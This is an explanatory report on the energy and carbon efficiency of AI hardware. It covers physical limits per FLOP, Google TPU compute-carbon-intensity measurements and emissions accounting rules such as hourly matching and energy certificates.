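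Measurements of Google's TPU v6e by Schneider and colleagues imply that it uses about 3 picojoules (3 × 10^-12 joules) per FLOP. That is a billion times Landauer's limit, but the limit applies to erasing one bit and a FLOP involves a great many, so it does not follow that chips could become a billion times more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. They also estimate that preventing random thermal motion from flipping a bit takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit. With 480 switches at that energy, one multiplication takes at least 10^-17 to 10^-16 joules. The TPU v6e uses roughly 20,000 to 200,000 times as much per FLOP.

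Much of the remaining gap comes from moving data. In *Impact of the Digital Revolution on Worldwide Energy Consumption*, Barlage and Shoute calculate that the American supercomputer Summit used 50 picojoules per FLOP, although a modern transistor can flip a bit with about 10^-5 picojoules. They attribute the difference to the many bits involved in each operation and, above all, to memory access. Dally's figures support this explanation. In a 45-nanometer process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, reading one from a small memory on the chip takes 5, and fetching it from a separate memory chip takes 640. Barlage and Shoute find this encouraging because engineers can reduce data movement even if transistors stop improving.

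Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how far the present technology can go. In their model, the energy of a FLOP is the sum of two terms:

transistors: energy per switch × switches per FLOP

wires: capacitance per meter × wire length × wires per FLOP × voltage²

They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew values at random thousands of times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. Dividing by 16 to convert to 16-bit arithmetic gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 200 times the H100's rated efficiency. If efficiency improved 1.4× a year, chips would reach that level around 2038.

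One standard deviation in the estimate of the remaining gain is a factor of five, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues mention an argument that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts. If that is right, the wires would use about four times as much energy as in the middle of the assumed range, and more than half of the remaining gain would disappear. The model also considers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it is optimistic for any task that depends on separate memory chips.

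Some of the 200-fold gain is already within reach. At its lowest voltage, Nvidia's experimental chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about one-fiftieth of the estimated limit. The 0.15-square-millimeter chip ran at a very low clock speed in this test, on data that was half zeros.

The estimate covers conventional digital chips that turn the energy of every switch into heat. Reversible circuits, which recover most of that energy, could in principle do better than both this limit and Landauer's, and so could some optical or analog designs for particular tasks. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that the energy efficiency of electron-based computers could improve by a factor of 10^11. Koomey and colleagues calculate that the industry had achieved a 40,000-fold improvement by 2009, which would leave a factor of more than two million. Ho and colleagues, who assume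 ordinary wires and practical voltages, estimate a factor of only 200.

### Efficiency in the largest data centers

Data centers allow a check on the recent rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024 (3.3× a year). The record for electric power has doubled every 10 months (2.3× a year). Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives growth of 1.4× a year in computing power per watt, or a doubling about every 23 months. Over 70 months at these rates, computing power would double ten times, with seven doublings coming from more electricity and three from better efficiency.

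The check is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing power from their electric capacity and the rated efficiency of the chips the owner mostly buys. Dividing computing power by electric capacity therefore largely returns the chip ratings. The trend in computing power also rests on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data within their likely errors, computing power grew by between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. If electric power grew 2.3× a year, efficiency could have done anything from staying flat to more than doubling each year, although errors in a site's electric capacity affect the figures for both computing power and electric power, and so partly cancel.

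Other figures point to a similar or slightly lower rate. An earlier count from Epoch AI found that between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power needs every 13, which implies that performance per watt grew 1.33× a year. A server with eight H100s draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 with about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, had opened with H100s less than two years earlier, so the gain is about 1.3× a year. Epoch AI rates all chips at 8-bit precision, so the recent improvement does not come from the move to 4-bit numbers.

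### Energy targets in place of Moore's law

Smaller transistors no longer automatically bring greater efficiency, so some engineers want to make efficiency the industry's main goal. In Arm's article, the engineer Rob Aitken proposed that performance per watt should replace Moore's law as the guide for product roadmaps. Users already depend on efficiency more than on transistor counts, because heat limits data centers and batteries limit phones. Aitken also wanted the industry's total energy use to fall, for the sake of the climate. However, his proposal sets no rate or date, and Moore's law gained much of its influence because suppliers could plan around its schedule.

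Organizations that sign the US Department of Energy's pledge, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades, aim to double the energy efficiency of chips every two years for twenty years, a 1,000-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional chips, and a gain that large over the H100 lies about one standard deviation above their central value, which implies roughly a one-in-six chance that it is possible. If the central value is right, chips improving at the pledged rate would reach the limit after about fifteen years.

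A target for operations per joule also needs a fixed number format. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of about 16. A company could count that as four doublings, or eight years of progress under the pledge, without improving its transistors.

So far, the largest data centers have roughly kept to the pledge, which requires efficiency to improve 1.41× a year. The pledge is unlikely to be the reason, because AI supercomputers were improving at nearly that rate before it existed. Companies have a commercial motive to improve efficiency when a site's electricity supply is limited. Bajarin observes that builders of AI data centers now compare systems by output per watt, which suggests that Arm's measure has caught on for that reason. The price of electricity is a weaker motive. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of power for an H100 cost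 about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

Aitken also aimed for lower total energy use, but this has not happened in AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

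## Carbon per computation

Energy per computation doesn't account for the emissions from making the hardware or for how the electricity is generated. Generating a kilowatt-hour releases about 840 grams of CO2e in West Virginia, which burns coal, and about 80 in Seattle, which relies on hydropower. David Patterson, a computer architect at Google, gives these figures on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society in his field. He is among the researchers who want a measure that counts carbon.

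### From energy to carbon

The most developed proposal is the compute carbon intensity (CCI) of Schneider and colleagues, which adds operational and embodied emissions and divides them by the FLOP performed. The unit is grams of CO2e per 10^18 FLOP. The operational part is

operational CCI = emission factor × (electricity used / FLOP)

where the emission factor is the grams of CO2e released per unit of electricity. The term in brackets is the inverse of performance per watt, so

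operational CCI = emission factor / performance per watt

Performance and power must both be measured averages for the whole machine, including the host computer. Google's emission factor for 2023 was 135 grams per kWh, after credit for the clean power it bought. Multiplying this by the TPU v6e's 0.86 kWh per 10^18 FLOP gives 116 grams, close to the published 118. Embodied emissions are 692 kilograms per chip, which comes to 38 grams per 10^18 FLOP when spread over the roughly 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP that the chip performs in six years. Adding this to the published 118 grams gives a total of 156 grams per 10^18 FLOP.

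Chips can rank differently by carbon than by energy. The older TPU v4i uses almost three times as much electricity per FLOP as the v6e. But with the regional emission factors above, and including embodied emissions, a v4i in Seattle would emit about 316 grams per 10^18 FLOP, compared with about 760 grams for a v6e in West Virginia.

### Measurements across Google's data centers

Schneider and colleagues studied five TPU models. Three are general-purpose chips for training and running AI models (v4i, v5e and v6e), and two are larger chips for training (v4 and v5p). They studied each machine as a unit, including the host computer and its four or eight TPUs. The figures include cooling but leave out network equipment and separate storage.

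Sensors in the machines' power supplies recorded average power every five minutes, and counters recorded the FLOP that each chip performed in the same interval. Measuring power made a large difference, because the machines' rated maximum was two to six times their average draw. The team averaged a month of power data, extended the result to a six-year life and added 10% for cooling and other overhead. To estimate manufacturing emissions, it combined parts lists and supplier data with imec's model of a chip factory.

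Comparisons between generations must also account for idle time. An idle machine still uses about 60% of its average power while performing no FLOP, and older chips stand idle more often as users move to newer ones. Without a correction, the data would overstate the newer chips' advantage. The team therefore sorted the five-minute observations by duty cycle, the share of time a chip is in use, and gave more weight to whichever model was less common at each level. If 30% of the observations at some level came from v4 and 70% from v5p, each v4 observation counted 1/0.3 = 3.3 times and each v5p observation 1/0.7 = 1.4 times. This weighting reduced the measured fall in CCI between v4i and v6e from 74% to 66%, and between v4 and v5p from 24% to 16%.

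| TPU model | In use since | kWh per 10^18 FLOP | Embodied CCI | Operational CCI | Total CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 2020 | 2.53 | 114 | 346 | 460 |
| v5e | 2023 | 2.16 | 103 | 295 | 398 |
| v6e | 2024 | 0.86 | 38 | 118 | 156 |
| v4 | 2020 | 1.93 | 79 | 263 | 342 |
| v5p | 2023 | 1.65 | 58 | 225 | 283 |

From v4i to v6e, total CCI fell almost threefold. A v6e causes about 1.8 times the emissions of a v4i, both in manufacturing and in use, but performs 5.4 times as many operations. CCI halved about every 2.6 years over this four-year period, the same pace as the slower version of Koomey's law. This match is expected because CCI has changed almost in proportion to energy per FLOP. Google applies one company-wide emission factor to all its chips, and embodied emissions make up a fifth to a quarter of the total for every model.

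The team also ran two identical training jobs on v5e and v6e. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and the other was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's ratings. CCI fell by 43% and 41%, a gain of about 1.7×. Schneider and colleagues round this to 2× and contrast it with a 3× gain across the fleet, but the 3× is measured from v4i. The fleetwide gain from v5e to v6e was 2.6×, so the like-for-like gap is smaller, 1.7× against 2.6×. Idle time may explain it, since the test covered only periods when the machines were busy and v6e may waste less power between jobs. Two jobs are also a very small sample.

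Emissions per training step, a fixed amount of work, fell by 39% in the reinforcement-learning job but by only 27% in the fine-tuning job. CCI fell by 43% in the fine-tuning job, so the v6e must have performed about 29% more FLOP per step than the v5e. Part of its apparent efficiency gain therefore came from performing extra operations for the same result.

### The January 2026 update

Google's next training chip, the 2025 TPU Ironwood, brought a much larger gain. Huang and Patterson (2026) report in *AI infrastructure efficiency* that CCI improved 3.7-fold from v5p to Ironwood. The average Ironwood performed about five times as many operations as the average v5p, while emissions per chip rose by only about a third. Because the gain from v4 to v5p was so small, the total improvement from v4 to Ironwood was about fourfold in five years, which means CCI halved roughly every two and a half years.

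CCI also fell for chips that had not changed. Between October 2024 and January 2026, v5e's total dropped 43%, from 398 to 228 grams, and v6e's dropped 20%, to 125. Huang and Patterson attribute the fall for v5e to a 72% increase in average utilization. If a machine's hourly emissions stayed the same, 72% more computation would cut emissions per FLOP by 42%, nearly the whole fall. But busier machines draw more power, so something else probably contributed.

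The emission factor is a likely cause, since the update used Google's 2024 figure and the earlier study used the 2023 one. The results for v5p support this explanation. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip's total CCI fell from 283 to 265 grams. But its operational CCI without credit for clean-power purchases rose from 605 to 712. The lower total therefore probably reflects more clean power credited to Google rather than better use of the chips.

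### Estimating the emissions of a training run

Multiplying CCI by the number of FLOP in a task gives a rough estimate of its emissions. Schneider and colleagues use GPT-3 as an example and ask what its training would have emitted on TPU v4:

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP × 342 grams per 10^18 FLOP = 107 million grams, or 107 tonnes

Of this, 25 tonnes are embodied emissions and 82 are operational emissions. On v5p the estimate falls to 89 tonnes. Jouppi and colleagues repeat the calculation with the updated v5p figure and print "83 million metric tons", but the correct result is 83 tonnes.

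In the two training jobs, CCI ranged from 37% below the chip's fleet average to 18% above it. The choice of hardware and electricity matters even more. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on older Nvidia chips, and *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (Kron, 2026) cites an estimate of 552 tonnes for the training, or about 1,760 grams per 10^18 FLOP.

### Figures for Nvidia chips

All measured CCI values come from Google employees writing about Google's chips. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the operation counters are internal. Google's purchases of clean power also lower the headline totals. Nvidia has published no equivalent measurements.

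Nvidia's closest comparable figures cover only embodied emissions, those from manufacturing. Nvidia puts these at 0.66 grams per 10^18 FLOP for the H100 and 0.50 for the newer B200, a fall of 24%. Google's figure for its TPU v6e is 38, but most of the difference comes from assumptions. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms for a board with eight H100s and a peak rate of 16 × 10^15 FLOP/s. To reach 0.66 grams, the board would have to run at that peak nonstop for about four years. That peak is also twice the rate without sparsity. If the board instead ran for six years at 17% of its peak without sparsity, the average utilization of Google's TPU v4, its embodied emissions would be about 5 grams per 10^18 FLOP, still leaving out the host computer and the building. Embodied emissions per board are rising, with Nvidia counting 2,274 kilograms for eight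 B200s, 73% more than for eight H100s.

Estimates that include operation come from models and vary widely. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which compares storing AI-generated content with generating it again, uses 83 grams per 10^18 FLOP for a GPU's electricity and adds 16% for manufacturing. The electricity figure assumes a trillion FLOP per joule, three times the efficiency that Google measured for v6e. At the same carbon intensity of 300 grams per kWh, v6e would emit about 260 grams in operation. Kron cites a range of 60 to 214 grams for six AI data center designs. Kron's working figure of about 1,000 grams is less useful because it draws on a misreading of Google's kilograms of embodied emissions per chip as grams per 10^18 FLOP.

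*Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates carbon per computation for training runs on Nvidia's A100 and H100 families, using hardware efficiency, data center overhead and the local electricity mix. For models whose training location is unknown, it uses the world average of 445 grams per kWh. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers both the manufacture and use of H100s at a French supercomputing center, but it reports emissions per hour of GPU use. Converting that figure to CCI would require knowing how many FLOP the chips performed in that hour. None of these sources can show whether an H100 in ordinary use emits more or less per FLOP than a TPU.

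### Rival measures

CCI grew out of a proposal in *New Computer Evaluation Metrics for a Changing World* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), in which Amin Vahdat, Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson recommended dividing "goodput" by emissions. Goodput is the useful work a system does on real tasks, excluding effort lost to waiting and hardware failures. CCI accounts for waiting, since idle machines emit without computing, but it counts operations that a failure later wastes. The effect is small for large training runs. Jouppi and colleagues report that 93% of the training effort for Google's Gemini 2.5 on v5p chips was productive, so correcting for the rest would raise v5p's CCI by about 8%.

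Vahdat and colleagues illustrated their proposal by comparing TPU v4 with its predecessor, v3, partly on hypothetical assumptions. V4 delivered 1.9 times the peak speed per dollar of purchase price. It did 2.5 times as much useful work per dollar of lifetime cost, 6 times as much per unit of data center power, and 26 times as much per gram of CO2e. Most of that last advantage comes from factors other than the chip, including the example's placement of v4 in a data center near clean power and v3 in an average location. Useful work per gram therefore depends on reliable systems and well-chosen sites as much as on good hardware.

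Carbon per transistor is closer in spirit to Moore's law. ElSayed, Elsayed and Abdelgawad (2025), in *Carbon Per Transistor (CPT)*, calculate it as

wafer emissions / (yield × transistors per wafer) + power per transistor × hours of use × emission factor

The formula favors chips with many transistors, even if those transistors do little. A designer could improve the result by adding mostly idle circuits, although the chip's total emissions would rise. ElSayed and colleagues conclude that manufacturing dominates a processor's emissions, but that conclusion depends on an arithmetic error. For an Intel desktop processor, they list 60 kilograms from manufacturing and 0.73 from operation. Their own assumptions (125 watts, eight hours a day for five years, and 0.4 kilograms per kWh) give 730 kilograms from operation, about twelve times the manufacturing figure.

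Other researchers multiply total carbon by running time and treat a lower result as better. This rewards speed as well as low emissions. A design that emits 20% less but takes 30% longer scores 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the original, so it counts as slightly worse even though the climate would benefit.

Grey-Stewart, Kong and colleagues, in *Quantifying Trade-Offs in Power, Performance, Area, and Total Carbon Footprint*, used the product to judge a chip that stacks new kinds of transistors on top of ordinary silicon. Stacking puts more memory close to the processor and saves energy, but the extra manufacturing steps raise embodied emissions per wafer by 31% on average. In simulations of a small processor that runs for two hours a day over two years, the stacked design was 2% better. This narrow margin depends on the assumed lifetime, because energy savings build up with use while manufacturing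 emissions stay fixed. It also depends on yield and the electricity supply, so they developed ways to compare designs when these are uncertain.

### Hard cases for CCI

CCI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If a chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast at the same power, moving all its work to 8 bits halves its CCI. A task's emissions also halve if it needs no more operations than before, but they fall by only a quarter if lower precision means that a model needs 50% more operations to train. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that counting all formats equally makes the effect of narrow ones hard to identify. Huang and Patterson list 8-bit arithmetic among the reasons for the recent gains. But Ironwood's fivefold increase in operations over v5p matches the increase in its peak 16-bit speed, which suggests that most of its gain does not depend on the narrower format.

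A better algorithm can reduce emissions without changing CCI. If every program in a data center needed 10% fewer operations and used 10% less energy, emissions and the FLOP count would both fall by 10%, and their ratio would stay the same. Huang and Patterson also credit CCI gains to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input. These models save operations, so most of their benefit should appear in the FLOP count rather than in CCI. Judging a service therefore requires the number of operations per result as well as CCI. If hardware cut carbon per FLOP threefold and software cut the FLOP needed threefold, emissions per result would fall ninefold. Software may be the larger factor, since Schneider and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given language-model performance halves every eight months.

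Idle chips raise CCI, as they should when it is used to measure the emissions from a company's computing. If one completely idle v6e machine were added for every v6e machine in average use, CCI would rise from 156 to about 265 grams, because the idle machine uses 60% as much electricity and has the same embodied emissions. Performance per watt calculated from the chips' ratings would not change. However, idle time depends on the operator, not the chip's designer, so Google's comparison between generations had to adjust for it.

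### Whether energy is the better target

Critics of carbon measures similarly argue that engineers can reduce the energy a program or chip uses, but most have no say over the power grid. Patterson quotes a colleague's version of the objection, "Energy is physics, but emissions is accounting." In *Is carbon the right metric for developers to optimize?*, Mytton points out that a program running on the same computer uses about the same power each time, while its emissions vary with the place and the hour. A developer whose software runs on thousands of laptops can test whether a change saves energy, but can't do much about the electricity each laptop uses.

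The objection is weaker for data centers. Mytton recommends energy for users' devices but considers carbon easier to optimize on servers, because a developer can choose a region with cleaner electricity without changing any code. Patterson assigns energy efficiency to chip designers and the search for low-carbon electricity to data center designers. Both groups can use CCI if its publisher also reports energy per FLOP, embodied emissions and the emission factor separately, as the 2025 study did. The total alone is much less useful, since it can fall because a company bought more clean power.

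CCI has so far given chip designers little information beyond performance per watt, because the two have moved together. Cleaner electricity would change that. Schneider and colleagues consider a future in which every Google data center gets 90% of its power from carbon-free sources, matched locally and hour by hour. The v6e's operational CCI would then fall to about 27 grams, below its embodied CCI of 38 grams, and a measure based only on energy use would leave out more than half of the chip's emissions.

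Counting carbon rather than energy can already change the decision about when to replace hardware. A v5p uses about 15% less electricity per FLOP than a v4, so a company that looked only at energy would replace its v4s. But the emissions from making a v4 already in service have occurred, so continuing to use it adds only its operational emissions, 263 grams per 10^18 FLOP. A new v5p adds 283 grams, including its manufacture, so keeping the v4 causes slightly lower emissions. Without credit for Google's clean-power purchases, the new v5p has lower emissions, at 663 grams compared with 709 for the old v4.

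## How accounting rules change a carbon figure

The comparison between the old v4 and the new v5p depends on how Google counts its clean-power purchases. No company on a shared grid can trace its electricity to a particular power plant, so every emission factor depends on a rule for dividing the grid's emissions among customers. Most companies follow the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a standards organization.

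### Three ways to count emissions from electricity

Companies report two emissions figures for purchased electricity under guidance from 2015. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines both. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the grids where it operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Those purchases need to match consumption only over a year, and the plants can be far away, because the United States and Canada count as a single market, as does Europe.

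Google developed a stricter version of the market-based method, which it calls 24/7 accounting. Under this method, a company gets credit for clean power only if a plant delivers it to the local grid where the company uses electricity, in the same hour the company uses it. The continental United States has 66 of these local grids.

Suppose a data center uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh, or 1,000 kWh) every hour, on a grid that emits 400 kilograms of CO2e per MWh. Its owner buys 240 MWh a day, the data center's entire consumption, from a solar farm that is on the same grid and runs for eight hours a day. Location-based emissions are 96 tonnes a day and market-based emissions are zero. With hourly matching, the solar power covers only the 80 MWh that the data center uses while the sun shines, so the owner reports 64 tonnes. If the solar farm were on another grid, the hourly-matched figure would be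 96 tonnes.

The three methods give very different results for Google's TPU v6e, using the company's emission factors for 2023.

| Method | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Operational CCI | Total CCI, with 38 grams embodied | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 316 | 354 | 11% |
| Hourly local matching | 212 | 182 | 220 | 17% |
| Market-based | 135 | 118 | 156 | 24% |

Google's power purchases lower its emission factor by 231 grams under market-based rules but by only 154 grams with hourly local matching. A third of the market-based credit therefore comes from power generated at a different time or on a different grid from the power Google used.

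Schneider and colleagues consider hourly matching the more accurate way to credit purchases. But none of the three methods estimates how far emissions would fall if Google switched a chip off, because that depends on which power plants would then produce less. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede (2025) note in *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* that in the short term, extra demand most likely draws on the plants that balance the grid. They assume that its effect comes closer to the grid's average over the years.

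### Energy certificates

Companies document their clean-power purchases with energy attribute certificates. A registry issues one certificate for each MWh of renewable electricity that a plant generates. Certificates can be sold with the electricity (bundled) or separately (unbundled). With unbundled certificates, a company can buy ordinary power from its local utility and certificates from a plant elsewhere on the continent.

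Under market-based rules, a data center owner in coal-powered West Virginia can report zero emissions for electricity it covers with certificates from an old hydroelectric dam in Washington State. The dam would have run anyway, and the coal plants burn as much coal as before. In principle, other customers should then calculate their emissions using a dirtier average that excludes all the clean electricity already claimed. Where no such average exists, the current rules let them use the ordinary grid average, so two companies can count the same clean power.

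Certificates reduce emissions only if buying them leads someone to build a clean plant or keep one running. In the SIGARCH post, Patterson argues that unbundled certificates are unlikely to do this because they are cheap and plentiful. Long-term purchase agreements have a better chance because a guaranteed income helps developers finance construction. Bundled certificates don't always reduce emissions either, since buying both the power and the certificates from an old dam adds no clean electricity.

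According to *Financial Times* figures that Patterson cites, unbundled certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy use in 2023, 53% of Microsoft's and none of Google's. Patterson works for Google, which looks good in this comparison, but the figures come from outside the company. Microsoft has since announced that it will stop buying unbundled certificates.

Clean-power purchases also don't reduce a company's other emissions. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that the company's emissions still rose.

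### Whether making or running hardware emits more

Accounting rules are also behind a dispute over which emissions computer engineers should reduce first. In *Chasing Carbon*, Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020) concluded from company reports that most of data center operators' emissions come from construction, infrastructure and hardware manufacturing. The reports follow the GHG Protocol, which divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as from burning fuel, scope 2 covers purchased energy, and scope 3 covers everything else, including suppliers' emissions. Facebook reported 5.8 million tonnes in scope 3 for 2019 and 252,000 tonnes in scope 2, a ratio of 23 to 1. Google's ratio for 2018 was 21 to 1.

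Scope 3 includes much besides hardware, such as business travel. Buildings and equipment accounted for at most 48% of Facebook's total, or about 2.8 million tonnes, still eleven times its scope 2 emissions. But purchases of renewable energy lowered the scope 2 figures. At Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, electricity use kept rising from 2013 to 2019, while reported operational emissions fell almost to zero.

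Schneider and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Google's AI chips, finding that operation caused about 70% of lifetime emissions by the market-based method and about 90% by the location-based method. Patterson, a co-author, attributes the disagreement to differences in the timing of manufacturing emissions, the treatment of clean power and the mix of servers.

Company reports book all the emissions from making a machine in the year of purchase. The Google study spreads them over six years, and spreads those from constructing the building over twenty. Making and transporting a TPU v6e and its share of the host computer causes 583 kilograms of CO2e, and running it causes about 357 kilograms a year by the market-based method. Excluding the building, manufacturing and transport therefore account for 62% of the chip's emissions in the first year if the company books them all at once,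 and 21% if it spreads them over six years.

This effect depends on growth. If a company buys the same number of chips every year, manufacturing makes up 21% of its fleet's reported emissions either way, because the company books one sixth of the fleet's manufacturing emissions each year. If its purchases double every year, that share rises to about 45%. A growing AI company therefore reports a larger manufacturing share than its chips have over their life cycle.

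Timing alone cannot explain the ratios that Gupta and colleagues found. Even if Google booked the v6e's full share of the building in the first year as well, embodied emissions would be only about 2.7 times operational ones, far below Facebook's ratio of 11. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how companies count clean power. Patterson blames unbundled certificates, which most large cloud companies use and Google does not. But Google's own ratio was 21, so unless its purchasing was very different in 2018, other clean-power credits must have had a similar effect, because any credit under the market-based method lowers scope 2, bundled or not.

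Patterson says the difference in servers matters less. The Google study covers AI machines, while the company reports also include storage and general-purpose servers, which use less power and so have lower operational emissions. The reports include office buildings and consumer devices as well.

For AI chips, the Google study's measurements are better evidence than company totals, though they cover only one company. *Carbon Connect* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the 2020 study, takes neither side and calls for better measurement. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede add up all of a computing center's emissions over twenty years, so the year in which it books a purchase hardly matters.

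### When manufacturing matters most

The cleaner the electricity, the larger the share of emissions that comes from manufacturing (the embodied share). For the v6e, embodied and operational emissions are equal when electricity emits 38 / 0.86 = 44 grams per kWh. With Patterson's figures for local grids, the embodied share would be under 6% in Bełchatów, Poland (760 grams per kWh), 36% in Seattle (80 grams) and 82% in Oslo (10 grams).

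*A view of the sustainable computing landscape* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) points out that manufacturing also accounts for most of the emissions from devices that people use lightly and replace often. Gupta and colleagues attribute roughly 75% of the emissions of phones, tablets and other battery-powered devices to manufacturing. They calculated that a Google Pixel 3 would have to run an efficient image-recognition program nonstop for nearly 1,200 days before the emissions from its electricity equaled those from making its chips. That is longer than the phone's expected life of three years.

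Chip factories can switch to clean electricity too, but this helps them less than it helps data centers because about a quarter of factory emissions come from gases used in production, which cleaner power does not affect. Schneider and colleagues estimate that if data centers and TPU factories both ran on 90% carbon-free electricity, manufacturing and operation would each cause about half of a v6e's emissions.

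### The revision of the electricity rules

In October 2025, GHG Protocol proposed requiring large organizations to match their clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver it to where the organization uses it. Smaller organizations could keep matching annually, and the proposal would also protect existing long-term contracts.

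The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, mostly from companies, industry groups and consultants. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favored hourly matching. Apple and Amazon were among the companies that wanted it to be optional. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) urged GHG Protocol to avoid changes that could undermine established ways of buying renewable power. Support for hourly matching was higher among emissions-reporting programs and data providers, while nonprofits and academics were split. The requirement that power be deliverable was more popular, with more support than opposition among nonprofits, academics and government bodies.

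Schneider and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt hourly matching. Google is expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation, according to Stauffer's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (2026). BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the nonprofit Climate Group launched a coalition of businesses to demonstrate round-the-clock carbon-free power. However, companies that buy power this way voluntarily may not want a rule that forces everyone to.

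One disagreement is about what the market-based figure is for. The GHG Protocol defines scope 2 as covering energy that a company both buys and uses, which is a reason to require that the purchase and the use coincide. Many opponents of this requirement reply that the market-based method describes purchases, so it needs no physical link to consumption.

The other disagreement is about which rule would cut emissions more. Schneider and colleagues cite modeling studies in which hourly local matching cuts grid emissions more than annual matching, even when a company matches less than 100% of its electricity use. Opponents expect the extra cost and paperwork to drive buyers away. Both could be right, because even if each hourly matched MWh avoided twice the emissions of an annually matched one, the hourly rule would avoid less in total if purchases fell by more than half. Gavin McCormick of WattTime,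 a nonprofit that analyzes grid emissions, instead favors crediting companies for the emissions their investments avoid, including on fossil-heavy grids where they have no operations.

GHG Protocol's standards board discussed the results on July 14, 2026. According to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a supermajority in an informal poll favored developing two separate market-based measures, each allowing different claims. One would require clean power to match consumption in time and place and to come from added capacity. The other would keep annual matching with broad or no geographic limits. The board has not adopted this plan or decided whether companies would have to report both measures.

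GHG Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It expects to consult on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Some disclosure may come sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

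### Comparing companies and years

Comparisons between one company's chips are sound if they use the same accounting method and the same year's emission factor. From TPU v4i to v6e, operational CCI fell by a factor of 2.9 under both location-based and market-based accounting, because the emission factor cancels out of the ratio.

Market-based figures are a poor basis for comparing companies. In 2023, Google's electricity emissions were about 15% higher than Microsoft's by the location-based method (9.3 and 8.1 million tonnes) but roughly eight times as high by the market-based method (3.4 and 0.4 million). Location-based figures compare the two companies' demands on the grid more fairly. However, a company that has paid for new wind farms gets no credit for them in these figures, so judging its purchases requires knowing where the plants are, when they generate and whether they would have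 existed anyway. Location-based figures could also become less comparable under the proposed revision, since companies on the same grid could use emission factors of different precision.

Energy per FLOP is the safest measure of hardware progress over time, because emissions per FLOP also change with the grid and with clean-power purchases. Manufacturing figures are even harder to compare across years, because companies keep widening what they report. Google's reported scope 3 emissions rose fivefold from 2017 to 2018 while its data centers' energy use grew by only 30%, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the jump largely to fuller disclosure. Switching to hourly local matching would raise Google's emission factor for 2023 by 57% without any change in what power plants emitted, so a trend that spans the switch is meaningful only if the company recalculates its earlier years.

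## Why total emissions can rise while each computation gets cleaner

Carbon per computation on Google's AI chips has halved about every two and a half years, but the climate responds to total emissions, which also depend on how much computing people do. Researchers call it relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than computation, and absolute decoupling when emissions fall while computation grows. Relative decoupling is common in computing, but evidence of absolute decoupling is scarce and disputed.

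### Four factors behind the total

Operational emissions are the product of four factors:

emissions = users × computation per user × energy per computation × carbon per unit of energy

The equation holds by definition, because the units cancel. It resembles the Kaya identity, which climate researchers use to break down a country's emissions. Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose that in one year the number of users rises 5%, computation per user rises 20%, energy per computation falls 15% and carbon per unit of energy falls 3%. Emissions then change by a factor of

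1.05 × 1.20 × 0.85 × 0.97 = 1.04

They rise 4%, although each computation emits 18% less.

Replacing the last two factors with compute carbon intensity would include embodied emissions. However, the identity doesn't show how the factors affect one another. If efficiency makes computation cheaper and people therefore use more of it, energy per computation falls and computation per user rises.

### Chip making, mobile data and data centers

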